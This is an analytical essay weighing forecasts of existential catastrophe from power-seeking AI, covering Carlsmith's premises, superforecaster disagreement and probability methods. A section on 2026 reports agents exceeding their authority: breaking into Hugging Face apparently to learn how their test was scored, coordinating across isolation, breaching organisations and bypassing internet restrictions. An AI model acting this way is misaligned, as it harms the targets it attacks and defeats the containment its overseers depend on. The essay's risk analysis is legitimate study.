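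Kokotajlo stressed that warnings also have to be the right kind. Anonymous 2 expected some to come from people misusing AI. The natural response to those is to restrict who can use it, which does nothing about an AI with the wrong goals. The natural response to an accident that looks like a software bug would also fail to address the AI's goals.

Levinstein thought people might give AI systems power voluntarily. There might then be no attack to repel, and people who depended on the systems would have reasons to leave them in place. Carlsmith imagined a milder version, in which an AI that had copied itself onto the internet or persuaded a company to work for it might become one more problem the world lives with. But Levinstein also remarked that humans are highly intelligent without being especially power-seeking. This favours the optimists, since it suggests that the failures might be less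 ambitious than Soares and Kokotajlo fear.

The gap between Kokotajlo's 95% and the panel's 5% makes more sense as a disagreement about what a trillion dollars of damage would imply. The damage could finally shock governments into acting. It could also be a sign that testing, regulation and earlier warnings had already failed, which would be a reason to trust the remaining safeguards less. Both are probably true to some extent. Carlsmith, at 40%, and Aschenbrenner, at 20%, give weight to both, whereas the panel's 5% is right only if the shock leads to an effective response nearly every time.

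### What AI agents did in 2026

Since July 2026, AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their agents exceeded their authority. In the most serious, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

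Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

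The damage was far below the threshold for High-Impact Failures. Nvidia is paying $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, so even destroying the company would have done only about 1.3% of the required damage. The agents were also in testing or training, whereas the premise covers only deployed systems. So far this fits the panel's expectation that people would find misbehaviour early. It is weak evidence about 2050, because pessimists also expect small failures before large ones.

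The causes are less reassuring. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, as METR concluded, they sought unauthorised access because it would help with another goal, which is the pattern instrumental convergence predicts. This favours Carlsmith over Thorstad, who wanted more positive reasons to expect that pattern. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence, because a badly configured test can send an obedient agent to the wrong target.

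The cooperation among hundreds of agents counts partly against Aschenbrenner's view that it would be hard for many AI systems to work together against their developers' wishes, but all of the agents belonged to one company. His best example was American and Chinese military systems, which would have opposite instructions, and nothing that happened in 2026 tested whether systems like those would cooperate.

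The time OpenAI took to notice is also a bad sign. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Because the victim noticed before the developer, the incident supports Aschenbrenner's faith in a world of many watchful institutions more than faith in a developer's own monitoring.

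In *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), The Next Web reported that a version of OpenAI's flagship model attacked unauthorised targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers ran the model before its release, with its cyber safeguards switched off. They found the behaviour in a simulation, as the optimists would hope, but it was more than four times as common in the newer model.

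### Whether the responses count as correction

By Carlsmith's definition, the companies corrected these failures. OpenAI contained the agents in July and stopped the affected training run in September. It is harder to say whether anyone corrected the cause.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. The agent that evaded the internet restrictions did so 23 days after that hold ended. Carlsmith feared this result from fixes that deal with one behaviour at a time, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the two incidents had the same cause. OpenAI went much further in late September, when it began a wider pause. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, which fits Aschenbrenner's prediction of how companies would behave.

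Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In February, it had dropped its promise to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The pause shows that a company can still stop for a few weeks without such a promise. The policy change supports Carlsmith's point about competition, because the condition for stopping now depends on what rivals are doing.

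Those rivals did not all stop together. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first. Neither launch was necessarily unsafe. But if only the developer that had the failure pauses, the others gain ground, which supports Lifland and Carlsmith's shared worry about the number of developers.

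The new rules are weaker than the pauses. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. This is poor evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim that societies are too cautious. An agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for AI incidents is more encouraging, because a misaligned system could easily cross borders, but the channel has not yet been used in an emergency.

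Governments can act faster when they want to. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. The order shows that a government can restrict a commercial AI system after release, which Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. It doesn't count as a response to misaligned agents, though, because it came a month before the Hugging Face attack and was an export control, which limits who may use a model.

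The events of 2026 somewhat weaken Soares's claim of a narrow band. Two leading companies halted valuable work because of incidents that did very little damage, so a system doesn't have to be nearly unstoppable before people take notice. But the pauses were voluntary, and most lasted weeks. Aschenbrenner imagined a moratorium on dangerous systems that lasted until people had solved alignment, and nothing in 2026 came close to that.

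Forecasters in the institute's 2026 survey, which closed on 10 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, had not expected governments to move quickly. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected a later date argued that companies would restrain themselves instead, which is roughly what happened in September. In the 2023 project, the sceptics had said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds, and the events since July are the first good opportunity to see whether they do.

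## Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe

For the sixth premise, forecasters assume that misaligned AI systems have permanently taken power from nearly all of humanity, and estimate the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave 95% and his reviewers' median was 85%, while the panel's median was 76.5% in the isolated round and 40% at the end. People who agree about how hard alignment is and how well governments would respond can still disagree here, because the answer depends on what the AI systems would do with the world and how much it matters that humans no longer decide what happens.

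### Two clusters of answers

Twenty of the 21 superforecasters in the isolated round gave a usable number.

| Answer | AI experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 6 | 1 |
| 50% to 78% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% or more | 2 | 7 |

The median of 76.5% is the midpoint between one person's 75% and another's 78%, and only two other people gave a number between 20% and 95%. Nobody working alone had chosen a number between 20% and 50%, the range that contains the final median of 40%.

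The split between AI experts and generalists is probably real, but twenty forecasters are too few to establish it firmly. If the seven low answers had been distributed at random among them, at least six would have come from the same group about 6% of the time.

Low estimates for this premise did not go with low estimates for the earlier ones. AI Expert #7 put Disempowerment at 33%, well above the panel's median, but Catastrophe at 20%. Non-experts #3 and #5 thought disempowerment very unlikely, at 1% and 4%, but were almost sure it would be a catastrophe if it happened. Thorstad, the most sceptical of the named reviewers, put Catastrophe at 98%.

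### What counts as a catastrophe

Some of the disagreement may come from definitions. Carlsmith adapted his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord, who counts any new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity". Under that definition, a world of flourishing AI minds could preserve much of humanity's potential even if biological humans had no say in it.

Ord deliberately left open how to measure potential. One simple measure is the best future still available. The problem, Carlsmith pointed out, is that AI rulers could still choose a wonderful future but almost certainly wouldn't. The alternative is to use the expected value of the future, but then bad news could count as a catastrophe, such as learning that the universe is smaller than people thought. Carlsmith didn't try to settle the matter, and told readers to use their own definition if they preferred.

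A forecaster who thinks of an existential catastrophe as extinction could accept that offer and reasonably answer 20%. Other forecasting projects have used narrower definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, so a future in which people lived comfortably under AI rule would not have counted. Under that definition, the sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the worried group gave 20%.

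The word "disempowerment" is no clearer. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats its meaning as a question to answer before estimating how likely a takeover is. Philosophers distinguish power *over* others from the power *to* do things, and humans could lose the first while keeping much of the second. Garfinkel told Carlsmith that the concept of disempowerment was the part of the report that most needed clarification. He could see that killing or imprisoning everyone would qualify, but not what else would. His test case was the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which is dominated by computer emulations of human brains.

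Carlsmith replied that extinction and persecution were close to what he mainly had in mind, but he also included worlds where AI deprives people of resources and opportunities, "especially on the types of cosmic scales" he thought possible otherwise. He found Hanson's world harder to classify. He tended to count emulated humans as human, and if they were not, his classification would depend on how deliberately people had handed over power. He called it an edge case if people had given up power through a long series of voluntary trades but most would have rejected the result on reflection.

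His mention of cosmic scales helps explain the 95%. Suppose AI systems leave ten billion people in comfort on Earth and use the rest of the galaxy for their own purposes. Someone who mainly cares about those ten billion people might see no catastrophe, while someone who thinks human descendants could have filled the galaxy with worthwhile lives would see an enormous loss, even if both expected the same events.

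### Reasons for a low figure

Aschenbrenner gave this premise a 50% probability, partly because he thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, as they did against the Nazis. The AI systems that ended up in charge would therefore mostly have goals that nobody minded very much. He imagined one that maximised GDP, properly understood, but neglected opera because its goal left out the intrinsic value of culture. He compared the typical result to a victory for a political party one dislikes. He also thought that present-day society already does something like maximising GDP, and that such an AI might do better than people, for example by settling space.

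Aschenbrenner's argument is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise, under which misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power in ways their designers didn't intend. People would be wary of such systems. Aschenbrenner could answer that the systems that do the damage might not be the ones that end up in charge, or that societies tolerate harm on that scale, as they do with climate change. Even so, the premise makes the mildest takeovers less likely.

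Aschenbrenner's second reason was that AI might have better values than humans. Evolution is crude but still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he saw no reason why training couldn't do the same. He also thought a smarter system might be more likely to know what is right. He halved the probability of catastrophe because of these arguments.

That halving accounts for all of his 50%. He had already allowed for the first reason in the fifth premise, where he counted mostly catastrophic takeovers. He said he would have given a lower figure for Catastrophe if he had included milder takeovers there.

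Others doubt that human control is worth so much. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that an AI that shared people's preferences might be as likely to cause a catastrophe as to avert one. If a human-led future would have been bad, losing it matters less. But this doesn't imply that an AI with arbitrary goals would do better, so it supports a somewhat lower probability for Catastrophe more than a very low one.

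Another reason for a lower figure is Tarsney's point that humans might have been wrong to refuse AI systems power. If the systems are conscious and have fair claims to political rights, a takeover might partly correct an injustice. Tarsney seems to have considered such cases a minority, since he gave a figure of 80%.

### Carlsmith's reasons for 95%

Carlsmith admitted that he hadn't thought much about this premise, but his report and his replies to reviewers contain a fuller argument than this suggests. He thought optimists would be mistaken to expect all sufficiently intelligent systems to come to share the same good values on the grounds that those values are "intrinsically right". An AI built to lose at chess would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became more intelligent, even after it had learned what people mean by "good".

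Intelligent agents might also converge on cooperation because it benefits them. Carlsmith found this argument more complicated, but noted that clever, strategic humans have committed many atrocities, and that an AI far more powerful than people would have less to gain from treating them well. He mentioned other grounds for optimism without analysing them, such as that the ruling systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence.

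Carlsmith answered Aschenbrenner's GDP example by arguing that value is *fragile*, meaning that few goals produce a good world when a very powerful system pursues them to the extreme. GDP and human welfare rise together today, but they probably wouldn't if a system pushed GDP as high as possible. He expected AI systems to have goals unrelated to what people care about, such as maximising clicks on a website, rather than evil ones, and he didn't believe that a system trained for clicks would acquire a human-like morality.

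The click example makes the case look easier than it is. An AI trained on vast amounts of human writing might care about people to some degree, and a powerful system that cared even slightly might leave them well off. Fragility is a good reason not to trust such a system with everything, but it doesn't show that the result would be nearly worthless in 95% of cases.

Carlsmith also rejected the idea that only mild takeovers would succeed. He thought that in most worlds where the first five premises are true, people would have wanted to stop the process and been unable to. The two men therefore disagree about Catastrophe largely because they disagree about Disempowerment. If people lose power because they don't object strongly enough, the systems that take over are probably tolerable, but if people can't resist, their failure to stop the systems isn't evidence that the systems are benign.

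Carlsmith's reply to the moral argument is less complete. He agreed that AI systems may deserve moral concern and that sharing power with them may ultimately be right, but he wanted humanity to choose that deliberately, once it understood what was at stake. This is a good reason to want humans to make the decision. However, his definition of catastrophe depends on the value of the future, not on how it came about, so an unwanted transfer of power to deserving successors might not count as one.

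### Whether some forecasters misread the question

A low answer could also be a mistake, as Carlsmith's table of reviewers suggests for Anonymous 2. A forecaster who forgets to assume the takeover will give the small probability that an AI catastrophe happens at all.

The panel's own numbers allow a rough test. Someone who made this mistake would probably give similar answers for Catastrophe and for the overall probability, because both would express the same belief. Three of the seven low forecasters fit the pattern:

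- AI Expert #4 gave 6% for Catastrophe and 5% overall.
- AI Expert #9 gave 10% and 15%.
- Non-expert #10 gave 20% and "20% or around 0%".

The other four do not. AI Experts #5 and #7 both gave Catastrophe 20%, but their overall figures were 0.2% and 0.8%. They can hardly have believed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 20% outright, unless they multiplied their answers without looking at the result. AI Experts #1 and #2 gave 0.1% and 5%, with overall figures of almost zero. Their answers are so low that they may have misread the question, although nothing else in their rows suggests that they did.

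The final round is evidence against the idea that many forecasters forgot to assume the takeover. They spent months on a platform where they could question one another's answers, and this error is easy to point out. Correcting it would have raised the median, but the median fell from 76.5% to 40%. The twelve newcomers might have misread the question too, but then nobody in the group of 33 corrected the error.

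Carlsmith's handling of the data also counts slightly against it. He corrected Non-expert #8's numbers to match the written review but flagged no such problem in the seven low answers, and in his public response he treats the 40% as a real disagreement.

The written reviews are the best evidence of how individual forecasters understood the question, and they are public for six of the seven who gave low estimates. A forecaster who discusses how AI rulers might treat people has understood the question, but one who explains why a takeover is unlikely has probably answered a different one. The review that isn't public is by AI Expert #4, one of the three forecasters whose numbers look suspicious.

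A new survey could settle the matter more cleanly by describing a finished takeover in the past tense and asking what probably happened to the people and how much of the future's value is gone. If the low answers rose to about 90%, misreading caused them. If they stayed low because the forecasters expected humans to live well, the disagreement is about AI goals. If they stayed low because the forecasters expected people to suffer but wouldn't call that existential, the disagreement is about definitions. On the present evidence, misreading probably explains some of the low cluster but not most of it.

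### Forecasting skill and ethical judgment

In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith wrote that he was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on the last premise because it seemed to him largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, not empirical forecasting. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that events eventually settled, but no event will settle how much it matters that AI, rather than humanity, decides what happens to the galaxy.

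Part of the premise is empirical, though. Forecasters may be able to judge as well as anyone what goals a victorious AI would have and whether people would survive under it. Carlsmith's point also doesn't support his own 95%. If the question is philosophical, the panel should be compared with the philosophers among his reviewers. Levinstein, Tarsney and Thorstad gave 90%, 80% and 98%, while Wallace gave no answer. These estimates are much closer to Carlsmith's than to the panel's, and Thorstad was not generally sympathetic to the argument. Three people approached by Open Philanthropy are a small sample, but their answers make the panel's 40% look low for anyone who accepts Carlsmith's definition.

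### The totals without this premise

Readers who distrust the Catastrophe answers can leave them out and look at disempowerment itself. The figures here are products of each group's medians.

| | All six premises | First five only |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reviewers | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| Panel, isolated round | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Panel, final | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Carlsmith made the same calculation for the final round. Leaving out the sixth premise shrinks the gap between his estimate and the panel's from about 25-fold to about tenfold, so differences over ethics and definitions, together with misreadings of the premise, can't explain most of the disagreement.

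In the isolated round, the premise made even less difference. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives a median of about 0.14% with all six premises and 0.18% without Catastrophe. Most generalists gave Catastrophe close to 100%, and several experts who gave it low answers had totals near zero from the other five premises alone.

The 0.5% may still understate how likely the panel thought AI was to end up in charge. Forecasters who reasoned as Aschenbrenner did would have excluded mild takeovers from Disempowerment, so the figure would omit those cases even with the last premise removed.

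## From six premises to one probability

The panel's final medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but its median answer for the whole outcome was 1%. That is higher than even the 0.5% probability of disempowerment implied by the first five medians, although every catastrophe on Carlsmith's route involves disempowerment. In the isolated round, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, which was higher than the median overall answer of 0.3%.

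### Multiplying medians

Multiplying a group's median answers can give a higher or lower probability than the median of its members' overall probabilities, even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters each give two of three premises 80% and a different third premise 10%. Each forecaster's overall probability is 6.4%, but the median for every premise is 80%, and those medians multiply to 51%. If each forecaster instead gives two premises 10% and a different third premise 80%, each one's overall probability is 0.8%, but the medians multiply to 0.1%.

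In the isolated round, multiplying the medians seems to give too high a figure. Twelve of the 21 forecasters gave at least one premise 5% or less, which keeps the product of their six answers at or below 5%. But they doubted different premises, so none of the six medians is below 13.5%. The medians therefore resemble the answers of a forecaster with no very strong doubts, and fewer than half the panel answered that way. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers first and then taking the median gives 0.14%, about a sixth of the figure from multiplying the medians.

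The final round could be the opposite case, but the individual answers from the spring aren't public. Some forecasters may also have given an overall probability higher than the product of their own answers, as several did in the isolated round.

Either way, 1% is the better summary of what the panel believed, because it is the median answer to the question about the whole outcome. Carlsmith's 5% is one person's overall probability, so it is fairer to compare it with the panel's median overall probability, which is 5 times lower, than with the product of its medians for the six premises, which is 25 times lower.

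### Forecasters whose answers don't fit together

When working alone, 18 forecasters gave a single number for the whole outcome. For five of them, that number differed from the product of their six answers. This table, based on Good Judgment's spreadsheet, lists those five.

| Forecaster | Product of the forecaster's six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Expert #4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI Expert #9 | 0.4% | 15% |
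| AI Expert #10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert #1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert #6 | 16% | 12% |

AI Expert #10's mismatch arises at least partly because Carlsmith averaged two sets of answers. The other two experts' mismatches are harder to explain. AI Expert #4's first four answers imply a 2.4% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, yet the expert's stated chance that this damage occurs and is followed by disempowerment and catastrophe is twice as high. AI Expert #9's first five answers imply a 4.1% chance of disempowerment, but the expert's stated total for all six premises is 15%. Both experts may have been thinking of AI catastrophes in general when they gave the total, or they may have trusted their overall impression more than their answers on the premises.

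Replacing the five stated totals with products lowers the median only slightly, from 0.25% to 0.2%. The mean falls more, from 2.6% to 1.6%, and the number of forecasters at or above Carlsmith's 5% drops from five to two. Much of the panel's apparent support for an estimate as high as his therefore came from people whose answers on the premises multiply to a lower figure.

Four of the five stated a total above their product. Good Judgment's extra survey question, which Carlsmith reprints, may have prompted some of these upward adjustments, because it included a warning that splitting an outcome into premises can bias the result downwards but no warning about the opposite error. Even so, most of the panel did not depart from their products.

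### The multiple-stage fallacy

The warning refers to an idea of Yudkowsky's. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. According to *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016), Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won. Yudkowsky thought that Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass the sixth stage if he had already passed the other five. A candidate who has passed five is stronger than Silver had believed, so his chance at the sixth is much better than 50%.

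Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of what goes wrong when people estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. People don't estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. Even those who know they should do this find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for events they are only imagining. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely, and a sceptic will be tempted to list more.

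An invented example shows how large the error can be when premises are related. Suppose four safeguards stand between a new technology and a disaster. A forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be careless, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, or careful, in which case each has a 10% chance. Overall, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the four chances gives about 6%. But if the first safeguard fails, the world is probably careless, so the chance that the second fails rises to 82%. If that fails too, the third has an 89% chance of failing, and if the third fails, the fourth has a 90% chance. The chance that all four fail is therefore about 33%, more than five times as high.

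Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about models in which disaster happens only if every layer of safety fails. He argues that even someone with no idea whether a given layer will hold should give disaster a higher probability than seems natural at first, because of how the layers depend on one another.

AI Expert #8's forecasts show the clearest sign of this error on the panel. This forecaster gave High-Impact Failures 0.001%, and Disempowerment 1% on the assumption that those failures had happened. Someone who sees a 1-in-100,000 event happen should conclude that they badly misunderstood the situation, and it is hard to see how they could remain 99% sure that disempowerment would not follow. AI Expert #6 seems to have conditioned more fully, giving High-Impact Failures only 2% but Disempowerment 50%.

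The correction would make little difference to AI Expert #8's total, which would still be under one in a million with Disempowerment at 50%. It would matter more for the final medians. If the panel had given Disempowerment 20%, as Aschenbrenner did, the product would have been 0.8%, close to the 1% the panel stated.

There is less sign that the superforecasters preferred middling probabilities. Almost a third of the 123 numerical answers they gave on the premises when working alone were near one end of the scale, with 20 at 95% or higher and 18 at 5% or lower. The fallacy also poorly explains the gap between the panel and the reviewers, because both groups assessed the same six premises.

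In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares wrote that his own 77% seemed a bit too low, probably because he had not allowed properly for the fallacy, even though he used only three premises. To reach 77% with six premises, a forecaster would have to average about 96% per premise. Kokotajlo, who also distrusted long chains of premises, gave an overall probability higher than the product of his premise probabilities.

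### Whether survival is the long chain

Soares and Lifland also objected that Carlsmith structured the argument the wrong way round. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Carlsmith's model as *conjunctive*, because all six conditions must hold for a catastrophe, and Soares's as *disjunctive*, because any one of several conditions could cause it. On Soares's view, many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Most of his hope came from the possibility that there is more time than he expects. His three answers imply a 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and 15 of those 23 percentage points come from the chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070.

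Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, where good players look for a position from which they are almost sure to win. For AI, that would be a position in which nobody can any longer build a misaligned system able to take over. Humanity might get there in stages, for example by persuading the main developers to slow down, or by using safe but weaker AI to police dangerous systems. Lifland accepted that, in principle, asking how likely a catastrophe is and asking how likely humanity is to reach such a position should lead to the same estimate of the danger. In practice, he expected the first question to produce lower estimates, because it draws attention away from the number of developers.

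The chance of a disaster can depend heavily on the number of developers. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A forecaster who pictures a single careful company might answer 5%. The risks are unlikely to be independent, since developers use similar methods and learn from one another's mistakes, so the true figure is probably lower than 64%, but it could still be far above 5%.

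Carlsmith said that estimating the chance of a good future would mean considering much that his report left out, such as people misusing well-behaved AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and mediocre futures. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody releases an AI that disempowers humanity, and that his report could have stressed this more. Lifland replied that people can ask which states would be stable without asking whether they would be ideal.

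Listing what has to go right can also mislead people. If survival depends on six things and a cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 26%. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities, which makes the risk look small in Carlsmith's argument, would make it look large in Soares's.

The two views differ on whether safeguards back one another up. In Carlsmith's argument, humanity survives if any one premise fails, so good emergency responses could save a world where testing and regulation had failed. Soares and Lifland doubt that one success is enough, because the next developer can make the same mistake a year later. Carlsmith's wording allows for this, since the High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment premises cover the combined effects of all deployed systems until 2070. A forecaster who keeps that in mind can answer Carlsmith's questions without bias, but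 must assign very high probabilities to some of them to agree with Soares.

### Replies to the fallacy

Carlsmith knew of these problems when he wrote his report, and replied that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do require many steps, and a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

Van Gelder points out that people are also thought to make the opposite mistake of not multiplying the probabilities in a chain. Someone told that each of a door's ten locks has a 90% chance of opening may feel fairly sure of getting in, but if the locks are independent, the chance is only 35%.

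Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics works (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each step conditional on the ones before it. For instance, he thought the cost of simulating a brain was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a society able to scan one would probably have very cheap computers. He accepted that imagining such a future is much harder than seeing it arrive, and that this is a reason to take multi-stage estimates less seriously.

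He also noted that businesses often estimate how many people will complete a process by multiplying the shares who complete each step, which he thinks works much better than guessing the final figure. But businesses can measure those steps and correct their estimates the following month. Nobody has such data on Carlsmith's last three premises, so the method's success in business is weak evidence that it works here.

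Carlsmith wrote a three-premise version of the argument to test whether the number of premises was driving the result. It gave about the same total as his six-premise version. The appendix also restates both versions as reasons to expect that things will go well, but this is a weak check, since he gives a 60% chance that humans keep control where he had given a 40% chance that they lose it. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to the short or long version. If the short version produced much higher totals, the number of premises would be the likely cause.

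### From 1% by 2070 to 6% by 2200

The panel's 6% estimate for a catastrophe by 2200 assumes that AGI exists by 2070, which is the main reason it is higher than the panel's 1% estimate. The panel gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, which implies a 2.4% chance (40% of 6%) that AGI arrives by 2070 and humanity then loses control of it, with disastrous results, by 2200. This figure leaves out disasters from AGI that arrives later. If the same 6% applied to AGI by 2100, to which the panel gave a 60% chance, the figure would be 3.6%.

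The rest of the gap, from 1% to 2.4%, comes from a broader outcome and a later date. The broader outcome includes the cases outside the six premises for which Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his 5%. Increasing the panel's 1% by the same proportion gives 1.2% to 1.4%. The extra 130 years would then account for the remaining point or so, roughly doubling the risk.

| What the figure covers | Chance |
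|---|---|
| All six premises, by 2070 | 1% |
| Other power-seeking catastrophes as well, by 2070 | about 1.2–1.4% |
| AGI by 2070, then catastrophe through loss of control by 2200 | 2.4% |
| The same catastrophe, assuming AGI by 2070 | 6% |

Only the first and last rows are the panel's own answers. The 2.4% is a product of two medians, so it may not match what a typical forecaster believed. The 1% also includes some catastrophes caused by APS systems that fall short of AGI, which the 2.4% excludes. The more of these there are, the larger the effect of the later date must be to account for the difference between the two figures.

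The 6% is much harder to reconcile with the product of medians. If the chance by 2070 were 0.2%, the broader outcome and the later date would have to account for more than nine-tenths of the 2.4%. The panel would have to think that any loss of control would most likely happen after 2070 or by routes outside the six premises. That is possible, but having to assume it is another reason to prefer 1% as the panel's figure.

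### Simulating the uncertainty

So far each premise has had a single probability, although most forecasters are unsure what number to give. Bates tried to include that uncertainty in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry to the Future Fund's 2022 competition, and concluded that the risk was probably lower than most people worried about AI believed.

Bates surveyed 42 people from three online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's model with some changes, such as dropping the 2070 deadline and adding a question to separate AI that escapes control from AI that someone deliberately uses to kill people. A computer picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen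 no sign of alien civilisations, another problem that involves multiplying very uncertain numbers.

Multiplying the average answers as if they were exact gave a risk of 18.7%. In the simulation, about half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave 50% or more. Low results were common because one low answer makes the product small. Bates summarised the runs with a single figure of 1.6%, but argued that people should look at the whole spread instead.

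The 1.6% depends heavily on how Bates averaged the runs. It is a geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds, so very small probabilities pull it down a long way. The ordinary mean of the same runs is about 9.6%. Commenters on the essay argued that the ordinary mean is the right one for decisions, and they have a good case. Suppose a gambler wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The probability of winning is then either 1% or 49%, and a fair price for the bet is based on the ordinary mean, 25%. The geometric mean of odds would give 9%.

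Another objection is that the simulation mixes answers from people with different worldviews. Suppose an optimist gives each of six premises 20% and a pessimist gives each 95%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% for the optimist and 74% for the pessimist, an average of 37%. If the simulation instead picks one of their answers at random for each premise, the average falls to 3.6%, because nearly every run includes some of the optimist's low answers. Mixing would make sense if each person were right about some premises and wrong about others for unrelated reasons, but it understates the risk if one of them is more right about AI in general.

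Bates accepted that this was the biggest weakness of the method and checked it by multiplying each respondent's own answers. The ordinary mean of these products was 17.3%, which mixing had reduced by almost half, to 9.6%. Mixing has a similar effect on the superforecasters' isolated answers. For the 20 who answered every question with a number, the mean of their own products is 1.5%, and mixing would reduce it to 0.9%. Non-expert #6 alone accounts for more than half of the 1.5%, so the effect on the panel depends largely on one person.

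The survey also measured disagreement among respondents, which is different from uncertainty about the future. Respondents recruited through online communities about AI risk may share mistakes, and Bates acknowledged that any errors in their estimates would carry over to the results. A low probability in one run of the simulation means that some respondent doubted at least one premise, perhaps without good reason.

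## How far to trust superforecasters on this question

How far someone who believed Carlsmith's 5% should move toward the panel's 1% depends on whether skill at forecasting elections and wars a few months ahead carries over to a question about AI in 2070.

### Reasons to defer to them

Superforecasters have a record of scored forecasts, unlike most other people who publish estimates of AI risk. Without such a record, it is unclear whether the things a person calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

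Superforecasters may also have the relevant skill. The panel read the same report as Carlsmith's reviewers, but people who read the same arguments can still weigh them differently. Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement comes from these differences in weighing. He thinks they are harder to argue about, and that successful forecasters may have their biggest advantage in weighing arguments.

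Superforecasters are also more independent of the people who worry most about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so experts who agree may be repeating one another's reasoning. The later premises are as much about governments, armies and companies as about software, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of how states respond to threats.

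Superforecasters' record against experts is less impressive than its reputation suggests. technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed the studies they could find. They were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but found few studies comparing them with experts. The often-repeated claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information comes from a study of the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The method drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, while the analysts used a prediction market. When the volunteers used one too, the two groups did about equally well.

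Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters outperformed the experts by about 3%. In response to the review, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment said that most of the research it covered did not include superforecasters, and that combining superforecasters with experts gives the best results.

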